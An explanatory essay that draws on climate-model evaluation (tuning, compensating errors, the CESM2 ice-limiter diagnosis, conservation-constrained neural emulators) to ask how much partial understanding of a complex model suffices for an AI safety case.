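# How much partial understanding of a complex model is enough for safety assurance: lessons from climate science for AI

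## What it means to understand part of a complex model

Climate scientists and AI developers both rely on computer models that no person can follow in full. A climate model simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice, and governments use its output to set emissions targets or decide how high to build a sea wall. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, produces text in response to text, and companies let such models write software and handle business for them. In both fields, people have to decide whether to rely on a model long before anyone fully understands how it works. Climate scientists have been doing this for decades. Developers who want to argue that an AI system is safe are in a similar position, but they have less experience and are working with a less familiar kind of model.

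### Climate models, language models and safety cases

The core equations of a climate model come from mechanics, thermodynamics and fluid dynamics, and a computer solves them approximately, as the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd explains in her half of Lloyd and Parker's *Confirmation and Climate Models* (2009). Modellers divide the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid of boxes, and the computer calculates temperature, pressure, wind and humidity for each box, one time step after another. LMD's *How does a climate model work?*, an explainer from a French meteorology laboratory, gives a box width of about 100 km. Recent models have reached box widths of about a quarter of a degree, or a little under 30 km at the equator, according to Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues' *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (2025).

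Most clouds are smaller than a grid box. For processes this small, modellers write parameterisations: simplified formulas that estimate the combined effect of a process on the whole box. In LMD's example, a rain parameterisation calculates how much of the water vapour in a box condenses, what share of the condensed water falls as rain, and what share of the rain evaporates on the way down. Each figure is an average over the box. Modellers base some parameterisations on established physics and others largely on statistics from field measurements. In its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, names differences between parameterisations as an important reason why models disagree.

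Dozens of institutions build climate models, each in its own way. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, or CMIP, asks them to run the same experiments with the same inputs, so that researchers can see where the results agree and differ. Its seventh phase is under way. In *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) expect more than 30 modelling centres to take part.

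A large language model contains no equations about its subject matter. Engineers choose an architecture, a fixed pattern of arithmetic arranged in layers, and fill it with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program then runs huge amounts of text through the network and gradually adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts the next word or fragment of a word. Later rounds of training reward answers that people rate highly. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, people specify how these models learn but not what they learn. A climate modeller with a question about clouds can open the file that contains the cloud code, but no engineer designed a part of a language model to do arithmetic or detect sarcasm. Where such parts exist, training produced them, and researchers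 have to find them afterwards.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power and on the railways wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. For example, the claim might be that a coding assistant will not leak customers' passwords when a company's programmers use it on the company's network, and the evidence might be test results and a record of what the assistant can access. The argument connects the evidence to the claim with reasons to think that the tests resemble the real work and that nothing important will differ once the assistant is in use. Those reasons usually depend on some understanding of how the system works, and the kind of understanding matters.

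### Three levels of understanding

Ryan O'Loughlin, Dan Li, Richard Neale and Travis O'Brien wrote *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) for climate scientists who had started to use neural networks. They wanted a basis for trust that would cover both the old models and the new ones. By "understanding" they mean knowledge that could serve as a basis for explaining something about the model, and they distinguish three levels of it.

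*Instrumental understanding* is knowing how well a model performs on a test. Lloyd's climate example is that global climate models all reproduce, to within 25%, the twentieth century's warming of about 0.5 to 0.7 °C. In AI, a developer might send a language model 1,000 harmful requests and find that it refuses 990. The developer would then know the refusal rate on that test but not what produces it.

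A climate model can match past temperatures even if parts of it are wrong. Lloyd describes a 2007 comparison of 11 climate models by the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl. The models differed by as much as a factor of three in the effect of aerosols (airborne particles, which on balance cool the planet) and by a factor of two in climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, yet they all matched the twentieth-century temperature record. At most one value of each quantity can be right, so some of the models must have matched the record through errors that cancelled. Kiehl was not very worried, because he expected future greenhouse warming to be much larger than the differences. That seems a fair answer for aerosols but a weaker one for climate sensitivity, because the effect of a twofold disagreement there grows as greenhouse gases increase.

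*Statistical understanding* is knowing how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, without knowing its inner workings. By that definition, some CMIP experiments provide statistical understanding of climate models, because modellers change the emissions of one greenhouse gas at a time and see how much warming each gas accounts for. For neural networks, O'Loughlin and colleagues cite work by González-Abad and colleagues (2023) on three networks that turn coarse climate data into finer local detail. The researchers used a saliency method, which calculates how much the output would change for a small change in each input. One network's predictions of temperature near the ground in North America depended most on air temperature at four levels higher up, which is reassuring because it makes physical sense.

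It is unclear how much reassurance these methods offer, because different ones can give incompatible explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues (2022), whom O'Loughlin and colleagues also cite, interviewed practitioners who use such methods, and 84% had run into such disagreements in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an online study, practitioners either settled these disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Even a correct map from inputs to outputs would not show how the network gets from one to the other.

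*Component-level understanding* is being able to identify the part of a model that causes a success or an error. In 1995, Gleckler and colleagues investigated why a set of atmosphere models implied that the Southern Hemisphere ocean carried heat partly northward, away from the pole. They suspected the clouds, so they replaced the models' values for the effect of clouds on incoming and outgoing radiation with observed values. When they recalculated the heat flow, it was poleward. In AI, Bau and colleagues (2018) identified groups of neurons in an image-generating network that seemed to correspond to particular objects, such as trees or doors, and switched them off and on. When they turned down the tree neurons, the pictures had fewer or smaller trees, and the rest of the scene stayed the same.

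Gleckler's team swapped some numbers that came out of the cloud formulas but never looked inside the formulas, so one might object that they didn't understand that part of the model. O'Loughlin and colleagues reply that the swap isolated the clouds as the cause, and that a known physical link between clouds and ocean heat supports the diagnosis. I think the reply works, but it also shows how modest component-level understanding can be, because the team knew where the error came from without knowing what was wrong with the formulas.

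Component-level understanding comes in degrees, as O'Loughlin and colleagues point out. A researcher may know only which part of a model causes an error, or also what is wrong with that part, or enough to predict how it will behave under untested conditions. The same researcher may know all this about one behaviour and nothing about another. The parts of a climate model also interact so heavily that their separate effects can't just be added together (philosophers call this fuzzy modularity). O'Loughlin and colleagues allow that understanding of these interactions may belong on the list as a further kind.

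For a safety case, the levels of understanding differ mainly in the conclusions they support about untested situations. A test score supports conclusions about situations like those tested. Knowledge of a component gives a reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere, but only if someone also checks that the component does the same job there.

### Epistemic opacity

No one can understand everything about a model of this size, so partial understanding is more than a stopgap. *What is a climate model?*, from the UK's National Centre for Atmospheric Science (NCAS), puts the code of a typical climate model at 18,000 printed pages. Someone who read them all would still not have followed a single run, in which the computer executes the code repeatedly for many thousands of grid points.

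Some elements of a process are relevant to whether anyone can know that its result is right. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of those elements at that time. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to the person if and only if they could not possibly know them all, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys holds that most computational science is essentially opaque to humans. Dividing the work among specialists who each vouch for a piece helps in a large experiment, but it does not help here because the computations are too fast and too complex for any group to reproduce or understand.

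Because the definition includes the word "all", one unknown element is enough to make a model opaque, even if people understand most of it. Humphreys remarks in a footnote that readers can define partial opacity for themselves if they want it. The phrase "at t" means that research can reduce what people don't know, even if it never reaches zero. Which elements are "relevant" depends on the job. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as essential to the justification, while another finds it too trivial to write down. Philosophers have long argued over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output in order to trust the display.

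A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of Humphreys's earlier book *Extending Ourselves* mentions two sources of opacity: a process may run too fast for people to follow, or there may be no explicit algorithm that links inputs to outputs. Climate models are opaque mostly because of the speed and volume of their calculations, since people wrote the rules. Language models are opaque for both reasons. Anyone with the weights can list the multiplications and additions behind an answer, but nobody has written down, in terms a person could check, the rule that led from the question to the answer.

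### Adequacy for purpose

If nobody can know all the relevant elements, we can still ask which ones matter for a given use. The philosopher Wendy Parker made this question more precise by disagreeing with Lloyd, who had argued that climate models gain support each time they fit a new kind of observation, and that independent fits to two variables count for more together than either does alone. In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, Parker (2009) replied that such fits might confirm only a narrower hypothesis, that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. We already know that a climate model is false as a full description of the planet. Someone who thinks observations have "confirmed the model" may trust results that those observations had no bearing on.

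Parker worked the idea out in *Model Evaluation* (2020), with two definitions:

- A model is adequate for purpose P in a particular *instance* of use if and only if using it in that instance achieves P.
- A model is adequate for P in a *type* of use if and only if using it in that way is very likely to achieve P.

A scientist might use a model to conclude, correctly, that greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often go wrong on other questions. A safety case covers uses that have not happened yet, so it requires a model that is adequate for a type of use rather than just in one instance.

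Parker illustrates a type of use with a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether the surge will pass set danger levels at particular places within 48 hours. The model is adequate if they are very likely to predict this correctly when they follow a fixed procedure, their computers have power, and the climate is like today's. Adequacy depends on more than how accurately the model represents the sea. A model can be inadequate because its equations, though accurate, are too complex for its users to draw an explanation from, or because one of its simplifications magnifies the usual errors in the starting data.

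The direct way to test a model's adequacy is to try it on a sample of the intended uses, but this is often impossible or unwise. For example, a model of how radioactive material would spread after a reactor breach should be checked before a breach happens. Evaluators can test the model on other materials in other places, but they must then account for the differences. If the test sites have simple terrain and the reactor stands among hills, success in the tests may be only weak evidence that the model will work at the reactor. To decide whether the hills matter, evaluators need some knowledge of how the model handles terrain, which more successful tests on flat ground will not provide.

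The philosopher Joel Katzav has objected that the standard is too demanding to be useful, since nobody can show that climate models predict long-term change to within a stated margin. Parker answers that evaluators can pick an easier purpose, such as showing which outcomes are real possibilities. That is sensible, but evaluators who do this have to stop making the harder claim. Wallis (2026) raises a different problem in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, using a case from microbiome research to argue that the approach can fail when the people who generate data are separate from the people who use it. Wallis writes about data, but developers of general-purpose language models face a similar problem, because they often cannot know what their customers will do with the model.

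### What "enough" depends on

We therefore cannot say how much understanding is enough until somebody states what the model will be used for, under what conditions, and how much error its users can tolerate. One climate model used for two different tasks illustrates this.

The first job is to project the trend in global average temperature over a few decades, given the greenhouse gas emissions, to within 0.1 °C per decade. Climate models have a respectable record here. *What does it mean when a climate model gets it right?* reports that a 1999 forecast by scientists from the UK Met Office and the University of Oxford matched measured global temperature up to 2012 to within a few hundredths of a degree. That is only one forecast. For models in general, Skeptical Science, a website that answers common doubts about climate research, compares observed warming of about 0.15 °C per decade since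 1990 with projections of about 0.10 to 0.35 °C per decade. The observation falls inside this range, but the range is wide. A projection of 0.20 °C per decade would have been within the 0.1 °C tolerance, while one of 0.35 °C would not.

The second job is to tell an engineer how much rain will fall in one mountain valley, so that the engineer can size a dam. Suppose the valley is 5 km wide and 40 km long. It covers 200 square kilometres, which is 2% of a grid box 100 km on a side. The model uses parameterisations to produce a single average rainfall for the whole box, ridges and plains included, so in effect the valley is missing from the model. Even on a 25 km grid, the valley floor would share its boxes with the slopes on either side. Local errors can partly cancel in a global average, but not in an estimate for one valley. The model's good record on global temperature does not help either,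 because in a comparison that Lloyd cites, accuracy on one variable did not in most cases imply equal accuracy on another.

Climate scientists judge their models by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose. A conference talk, *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), describes how they gave less weight to some models from CMIP's sixth phase, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. How much understanding is enough also depends on the decision being made. *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models* criticises detailed local projections, but accepts that rough knowledge of what is coming may well be enough to justify cutting emissions.

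The same three things need to be specified for a language model. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests. An office that uses it to draft 1,000 letters a day would get about one bad draft every ten days, and a clerk who reads every letter before it is sent would probably catch it. A public service that handles ten million requests a day, with nobody reading the answers, would give 1,000 harmful answers daily. A test score may be enough understanding for the office. The developers of the public service would also want to know what triggers the failures, because some of their users will look for them.

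## How climate scientists check processes and components

A climate model may reproduce the temperatures of the past century because its developers, who already knew those temperatures, adjusted it until it did. Such adjustments can hide an error instead of removing it. Climate scientists therefore also check whether a model simulates particular processes correctly, such as the formation of rain in a cloud. When it doesn't, they try to trace the error to a part of the code.

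### Tuning and compensating errors

Parameterisations contain numbers that neither theory nor measurement settles, such as the speed at which ice crystals fall through a cloud. Tuning means choosing these numbers so that the model's output is acceptably close to selected observations. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 23 modelling centres, 22 of which said they adjusted parameters to get properties such as the planet's energy balance right.

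Climate modellers have little choice but to adjust their models. An error of 1 watt per square metre in the balance between absorbed sunlight and escaping heat typically shifts a model's global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds have a net cooling effect of about 20 watts per square metre, and scientists know its size only to within several watts. A 5% change in that effect is about 1 watt per square metre, enough to make a model visibly too warm or too cold. Modellers adjust clouds most often. If they make ice crystals fall faster, for example, the model has less ice cloud, so it absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat to space.

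Tuning can make a model fit the chosen observations by offsetting one error with another, which Hourdin and colleagues call overtuning. Model developers commonly find that replacing a crude parameterisation with a better one worsens the overall match to observations, because the old settings had compensated for the old fault.

Twentieth-century warming is especially easy to match in this way. Hourdin and colleagues approximate a model's warming as

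ΔT ≈ F / (κ − λ)

Here F is the forcing, the net change that greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences make to the planet's energy balance, and κ is the heat that the deep ocean takes up per degree of warming. The feedback parameter λ is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the higher the model's climate sensitivity. Take two invented models, both with κ = 0.8. Model A has λ = −0.8 and a forcing of 1.6, so it warms by 1.6/(0.8 + 0.8) = 1 °C. Model B has λ = −1.6 and a forcing of 2.4, so it warms by 2.4/(0.8 + 1.6) = 1 °C. Both match a recorded warming of 1 °C, although A is twice as sensitive as B. If greenhouse gases then add another 2.4 watts per square metre, A warms by a further 1.5 °C and B by only 1 °C.

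Kiehl compared real models in 2007 and found this pattern, with the more sensitive models having the smaller forcing. Modellers disagree about whether to tune to the temperature record. In the survey, 35% of respondents rated it very important or decisive in development, while 30% would not consider it. Even a team that ignores the record on principle may stop adjusting a sensitive setting once the match looks good. CMIP5 did not require centres to document their tuning, so outsiders often could not tell whether a model matched the record because it had been tuned to do so.

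CM3, a model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, is a documented case of a right answer for the wrong reasons. In *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013) made two alternative versions by changing uncertain cloud settings. All three versions had almost the same climate for 1981–2000, but the original warmed by 0.22 °C over the twentieth century, one alternative by 0.57 °C, and the other hardly at all. Observed warming was 0.53 to 0.59 °C. The versions differed mainly in how strongly aerosols cooled the planet by making clouds brighter and longer-lasting.

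*Evaluating cloud tuning in a climate model with satellite observations* (Suzuki, Golaz and Stephens, 2013) tested three values of one model setting, the droplet size at which a cloud starts to rain, against satellite observations of rain formation. The three values ranked in opposite order on rain formation and temperature trend. The version that warmed by 0.57 °C had the most realistic temperature trend and the least realistic rain. The model must therefore contain at least one other error, which the unrealistic rain was offsetting. The satellite comparison did not show where that error was.

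Suzuki and colleagues checked a process, which is different from diagnosing a component. In *Reviewer comments and our responses*, O'Loughlin and colleagues distinguish processes in the climate from components of the model and point out that the two need not correspond. The coupler, which links the model's atmosphere and ocean, is a component but not a climate process. Cloud feedback, the way changes in clouds amplify or dampen warming, is a climate process, but no single parameterisation produces it. So when a process check fails, someone still has to find the code responsible.

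Failed tuning can help in the search for a model's faulty parts. In slides for a 2025 workshop, CESM (2025), the US project that develops the Community Earth System Model, described a version without a background mixing term, in which the air over the Indian Ocean and western Pacific was too dry. Retuning with a semi-automated tool helped a little, but both regions stayed too dry and the southeastern Pacific became even drier. The presenters concluded that something in the model's structure was preventing further improvement. The failed retuning narrows the search by ruling out the settings they tried, but it does not identify the faulty part.

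### Ocean heat flowing the wrong way

Climate scientists can identify a faulty part of a model by replacing its output with observations and checking whether the error goes away. Gleckler, Randall and colleagues (1995) used this method in *Cloud-radiative effects on implied oceanic energy transports*. They found that simulated clouds were why 15 atmosphere models implied ocean heat transport in the wrong direction.

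Instead of simulating the ocean, the models used realistic sea temperatures and sea ice, and each calculated how much heat entered or left the sea surface at every latitude. If the ocean as a whole is neither warming nor cooling, currents must carry heat from the latitudes where it enters to those where it leaves. The researchers added up the surface heat flow from the South Pole northwards to calculate how much heat the ocean would have to carry across each latitude. In many of the models, the ocean in the southern hemisphere would have had to carry heat north, whereas observational estimates put the flow at more than a million billion watts towards the pole in each hemisphere. Comparing the surface heat flows directly with measurements would not have exposed the problem, because the measurements were so uncertain that the models generally fell within their range.

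When the researchers swapped in satellite measurements of how much sunlight clouds reflect, the southern heat flow turned towards the pole in most of the models. The simulated clouds at low latitudes had reflected too much sunlight, so the tropical ocean took in too little heat to export.

Many people concluded that clouds were the main problem. But three years later, James Hack found that one US model had improved mainly because a new convection scheme reduced heat loss through evaporation from the tropical ocean. Gleckler (2004), in *On the Sensitivity of Atmospheric Model Implied Ocean Heat Transport*, returned to the question with 17 newer simulations. This time he corrected the sunlight reaching the sea surface and, separately, the heat lost through evaporation. The two corrections had effects of similar size. Many models let too little sunlight into the tropical ocean and also took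 too much heat out of it.

The 1995 result still holds, because correcting the clouds was enough to reverse the flow in most of the models, but it never showed that the clouds were the only fault. Gleckler acknowledges that the later comparison has a weakness too, since it relies on estimates of heat flow at the sea surface, which are less reliable than satellite measurements from above the atmosphere.

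### An ice age that was too cold

Version 2 of the Community Earth System Model (CESM2) had a climate sensitivity above 5 °C, while earlier versions were at or below 4 °C. Comparing the model with the twentieth-century record did not reveal this problem, because CESM2 reproduced the observed warming well. It also matched present-day observations better than its predecessor in many comparisons.

In *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model*, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested CESM2 on the Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. Ice sheets and low greenhouse gas levels affected the climate much more strongly then than people have since 1850, and scientists can estimate the temperature from natural traces such as the chemistry of marine sediments. According to those estimates, the world was about 4.4 to 6.8 °C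 colder than in preindustrial times. CESM2 simulated a world more than 11 °C colder, while the previous version of the model had simulated much less cooling. Zhu and colleagues concluded that CESM2's high sensitivity was incompatible with the ice-age evidence.

The group looked for the cause in a follow-up study the next year. They took a coarser version of CESM2, which needs less computing power, and replaced its new cloud schemes with the older ones, one at a time. They did not retune the model between ice-age runs, so any change in the cooling had to come from the replacement. They also tried two changes within the new schemes. The table gives the ice-age cooling after 100 simulated years and the climate sensitivity from a separate set of runs.

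| Version of the model | Ice-age cooling (°C) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All new cloud schemes | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| All older cloud schemes | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Older turbulence scheme only | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Older cloud microphysics only | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Older ice formation only | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| New schemes, ice limiter removed | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| New schemes, limiter removed and shorter time step | 6.4 | 4.0 |

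The turbulence scheme made almost no difference. The group suspected the microphysics, which covers the behaviour of droplets and ice crystals, and the new scheme for how ice forms. In the microphysics, they focused on a limiter, which caps the number of ice crystals in a cloud. Developers had written the cap for an earlier scheme and had not updated it when they added a new way for ice to form. As a result, the new process could add to the mass of ice in a cloud but not to the number of crystals, so the crystals grew too large and fell out.

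Cloud ice matters for climate sensitivity because some of it turns to liquid as the planet warms. Liquid droplets are smaller than ice crystals and reflect more sunlight for the same amount of water, so this change offsets some of the warming. A model whose clouds contain too little ice underestimates this effect.

When the group removed the limiter, the number of ice crystals at northern mid-latitudes rose to roughly ten times what observations support. They then ran the model's microphysics every 75 seconds instead of every 600, and the number fell. A recalibrated version with both changes had a sensitivity of about 4 °C and still simulated twentieth-century warming well. The model's developers have since adopted part of this repair. In slides from February 2026, CESM (2026) reports that version 3 has a lower sensitivity than version 2 and attributes this to the removal of the limiter and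 other improvements to the microphysics.

The limiter was a real coding fault, and removing it lowers CESM2's climate sensitivity, but it is less clear that the sensitivity falls because the clouds become more realistic. In *On the Links Between Ice Nucleation, Cloud Phase, and Climate Sensitivity*, McGraw, Storelvmo and colleagues adjusted CESM2 so that the global mix of ice and liquid in its clouds matched satellite observations, and then tried different schemes for forming ice. After that adjustment, the schemes all gave a similar, strongly amplifying cloud feedback. According to a preprint of the study, CESM2's ice formation seemed to give more realistic clouds of mixed ice and liquid with the fault than with it corrected. A later assessment, *Is the High ECS in CESM2 Degrading Transient Climate Change Projections*, says only that the limiter may be partly responsible for the high sensitivity.

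### Low clouds and the sign of cloud feedback

Work on single components can also change what a whole field believes. In its third assessment report, published in 2001, the IPCC could not say whether changes in clouds would add to global warming or reduce it. It attributed this partly to "the still inadequate representation of boundary-layer processes". The boundary layer is the lowest part of the atmosphere, where the surface stirs the air. Models badly simulated the stratocumulus in this layer, which are low sheets of cloud that cover large areas of cool ocean.

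O'Loughlin and colleagues describe how Grenier and Bretherton improved a standard turbulence scheme in the same year. The scheme already treated turbulence as mixing that strengthens with the air's turbulent energy. Grenier and Bretherton added a more accurate calculation of mixing near the sharp jumps in temperature and humidity that often cap a cloud layer. They also included the turbulence produced when cloud tops cool by radiating heat, which helps sustain stratocumulus. Many models came to use variations on this scheme or similarly sophisticated ones, and their simulations of stratocumulus improved. By its sixth report in 2021, the IPCC had high confidence that changes in clouds would, overall, cause additional warming.

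O'Loughlin and colleagues credit better boundary-layer schemes with part of this shift. They cite the history of the schemes and a comparison of three generations of models, in which the estimated effect of cloud changes moves steadily towards warming. This is weaker evidence of cause than the CESM2 swaps, because much else changed in climate models over those twenty years. But tuning to a known answer is a less likely explanation here, because the developers were trying to simulate low clouds properly and had no particular sign of feedback to aim for.

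### Perturbed-parameter ensembles

Swapping schemes works when researchers already know which ones to suspect. To search more widely, they can build a perturbed-parameter ensemble by running one model many times with different values for its uncertain settings. The equations stay the same, so differences between the runs must come from the settings.

*Radiative and Precipitation Processes Make it Easier to Match the Temperature Record* (Song, Werapitiya and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble of 262 versions of CESM2's atmosphere model. The versions differ in 45 settings for aerosols, clouds, turbulence and convection, each varied within a range that experts chose. Trying just two values of every setting in every combination would take about 35 trillion runs, so the ensemble's designers used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a limited number of runs evenly over each setting's range.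 For each version, Song and colleagues compared a present-day simulation with one in which the sea was 4 °C warmer and another with 1850 aerosol emissions. They discarded 45 versions in which ice cloud covered more than half of the tropics.

In the remaining versions, stronger aerosol cooling tended to go with a cloud feedback that amplified warming more. These two effects offset each other in the historical record, as they did in Kiehl's comparison, although nobody had tuned these versions to match the record. The researchers trace the pattern to cloud physics, particularly how efficiently clouds turn their water into rain. A model can therefore match past temperatures because its errors cancel, even if the modelling team never tuned it to them. This makes a match to the record weaker evidence about future warming, whatever the team's tuning policy. The researchers found the pattern in the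 atmosphere part of a single model, so the strength of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

Ensembles can also make tuning more cautious. In a method called history matching, modellers repeatedly rule out settings that give unacceptable results, rather than searching for the single best combination. The spread among the remaining settings measures how loosely the observations constrain them. If no combination gives acceptable results, the fault probably lies in the model's structure, as in the CESM retuning. That does not show which formula is wrong, though, and a faulty formula can go unnoticed if some combination of settings compensates for it.

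### Hierarchies of models

In 2005 the climate scientist Isaac Held argued that researchers can understand complex climate models only by building a hierarchy of models, from simple to comprehensive, and studying how behaviour changes as they add or remove each source of complexity. Stephen Schneider had similarly argued in 1979 that researchers need to add one change at a time, at every level of complexity, to separate cause from effect.

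The formula for warming given above is near the bottom of such a hierarchy, since it reduces the planet to three numbers. Models of a single column of air are higher up, followed by atmosphere models with a simplified ocean, and the full coupled models are at the top. In an early use of the idea, Schneider investigated in 1975 why one-dimensional models and a global model gave different values for climate sensitivity. The differences he examined included the treatment of radiation and the layering of the air near the poles.

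Researchers now use simpler models to check parameterisations before adding them to a full model. They run one column of the global model alongside a simulation of the same patch of sky that is detailed enough to form clouds without a cloud parameterisation. The detailed simulation provides quantities that are hard to measure with instruments, such as how fast a rising plume of cloudy air mixes with the air around it. Hourdin and colleagues recommend using these comparisons to set an acceptable range for each parameter, and staying within it when tuning the whole model. This would make it harder for one error to mask another, though modellers might have to accept a worse match to the global record.

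A result from a simple model may not hold in a more complex one, so researchers have to check it at each step up the model hierarchy. The hierarchy is useful because when a result fails, they know what they had just added to the model.

### Fuzzy modularity

Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg raised the main objection to these checks in 2010. They argued that it is hard or even impossible to attribute a climate model's successes and failures to particular assumptions, because the parts of a model exchange information continually during a run and their effects do not simply add up. They called this "fuzzy modularity". They also argued that old design decisions become so deeply buried in the code that nobody can understand or criticise them any more.

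O'Loughlin and colleagues answer Lenhard and Winsberg mainly by pointing to cases where modellers have found the faulty component. They write in *Reviewer comments and our responses* that if Lenhard and Winsberg were right, the improvement of climate models would look like a miracle. They also cite Steve Easterbrook, who studied several modelling centres first-hand and found that modellers understand and question the old decisions in their code.

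A model's improvement is limited evidence that scientists can attribute its errors to particular parts, because tuning can make a model fit better without anybody understanding why. The swap experiments are stronger evidence, because researchers changed one part, held the others fixed, and saw a specific error shrink.

But the same experiments also illustrate the objection. In the CESM2 table, replacing the new cloud schemes with the older ones lowers the climate sensitivity by 2.4 °C. Restoring only the older microphysics lowers it by 1.8 °C, or three-quarters of that total, and restoring only the older ice formation lowers it by 2.3 °C, or nearly all of it. These apparent shares add up to about 170%. Each swap correctly identifies a part that matters, but there is no single answer to how much of the excess each part caused.

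Modellers still struggle to explain some behaviour, such as how climate models generate, or fail to generate, the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of rain that travels eastwards around the tropics every month or two. A list of successful diagnoses leaves out failed searches, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. O'Loughlin and colleagues accept that fuzzy modularity limits how far people can understand a model, and suggest that climate sensitivity may lack a complete explanation in terms of components.

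### What a successful diagnosis justifies

After a well-controlled swap, researchers know that changing a specific part of one model changes a specific error under the conditions they tested. That is enough to justify repairing the part and distrusting results that depend on it. For example, Zhu and colleagues concluded from CESM2's ice age simulation that the model's projections of future warming are probably too high.

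They said the same of other models with similarly high sensitivity. At the time, eight CMIP6 models, including CESM2, had reported sensitivities above 5 °C. The ice-age evidence applies to the other seven to the extent that high sensitivity makes them cool too much as well. The limiter is relevant only to models that contain the same code, so the developers of models without it have to look for faults in their own code.

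A repair also doesn't show that the rest of the model is sound. If two errors were cancelling, fixing one exposes the other, and the overall score may get worse although the model has improved. The score can also rise because the repair happens to offset another error. A better test is whether the repaired part now simulates its own process correctly, on data that nobody used to find the fault or choose the repair. Zhu's group had chosen their changes with the ice age in mind, so the recalibrated model's more realistic simulation of it was no longer an independent test. Satellite observations of today's clouds were closer to an independent test. Against them, the new version placed clouds more accurately but did slightly worse on the pattern of sunlight they reflect.

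A model with a diagnosed fault may still be fit for some uses. The later assessment of CESM2 was meant to advise users on the model's fitness for various applications, consistent with Parker's view that adequacy depends on the purpose. Someone studying a process that cloud ice hardly affects may have little reason to stop using the model.

The same limits would apply to an AI developer who traces a harmful behaviour to one part of a network and repairs it. The repair supports a claim only about that behaviour in that network, under the conditions tested. CESM2 had performed well in its everyday tests, and its excessive sensitivity became obvious only when researchers used it to simulate the ice age, when conditions were far outside those of the past century. They recognised the failure because they had independent evidence of how cold the ice age was. To find hidden faults in the same way,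 a developer needs test conditions well outside ordinary use and a reliable way of knowing how the network should behave there.

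## Neural-network climate models tested outside their training data

Climate scientists have begun to train neural networks to replace part or all of a climate model. These networks are the part of climate modelling most like language models, because they also learn their rules in training, but the atmosphere they imitate obeys known physical laws. If a network relies on a shortcut that works only in familiar conditions, researchers can often expose the shortcut by checking the network's output against those laws or by running it in a climate absent from its training data.

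### Three networks and four conservation laws

Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, trained networks to do the job of a cloud parameterisation. The training data came from a three-month simulation of an ocean-covered planet, using a model that runs a small, detailed cloud simulation inside each grid box. Each network receives 304 numbers describing a column of air and returns 218 describing the effect of clouds on it. These numbers must satisfy four conservation laws, for energy, water, infrared radiation and sunlight. Even small imbalances matter, since the warming effect of carbon dioxide is only a few watts per square metre.

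The researchers compared three designs:

- Training for the *free* network minimised its error and nothing else.
- Training for the *penalised* network minimised αP + (1 − α)E, where E is the mean squared error and P measures how badly the output breaks the four laws. One version had α = 0.01 (a light penalty) and another α = 0.5 (a heavy one).
- The *built-in* network calculates only 214 of the outputs. Fixed layers then work out the last four from the laws, much as a bookkeeper fills in the last line of an account so that it balances.

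They tested each network on the same ocean planet and on one whose surface was 4 °C warmer everywhere. The table gives the mean squared error and the violation of the laws, with a simple linear regression for comparison. Both are in units of (W/m²)², so a mean squared error of 156 means a typical error of about 12 W/m².

| Method | Error, training climate | Error, 4 °C warmer | Violation, training climate | Violation, 4 °C warmer |
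|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 156 | 633 | 458 | 300,000 |
| Lightly penalised | 154 | 471 | 125 | 2,000 |
| Heavily penalised | 177 | 496 | 5 | 470 |
| Built-in | 169 | 567 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Linear regression | 295 | 747 | 28 | 265 |

In the training climate, the free network was more accurate than the built-in and heavily penalised networks and about as accurate as the lightly penalised one. In the warmer climate it was the least accurate of the four, and its average violation grew more than 600-fold. O'Loughlin and colleagues suggest that it may have scored well in the training climate for the "wrong" reasons. The violations support this suggestion, because the network was already violating the laws badly there.

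But obeying the laws more closely did not make a network more accurate. The built-in network obeyed them almost perfectly, yet both penalised networks had smaller errors in the warmer climate. All four networks had larger errors there than the linear regression had in the training climate. The 2019 paper expressed optimism that constraints help networks perform well in new conditions, but the same group's *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020) reports that penalised and built-in networks both "fail to generalize to unseen climates".

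A conservation law fixes a total without fixing the parts. Suppose two outputs must add up to a known amount, and the network gets them wrong by e₁ and e₂. The squared violation is

(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂

A built-in law forces the model's errors to sum to zero, but errors of +5 and −5 satisfy it as well as errors of 0 and 0. Tuning can make errors cancel in the same way in an ordinary climate model.

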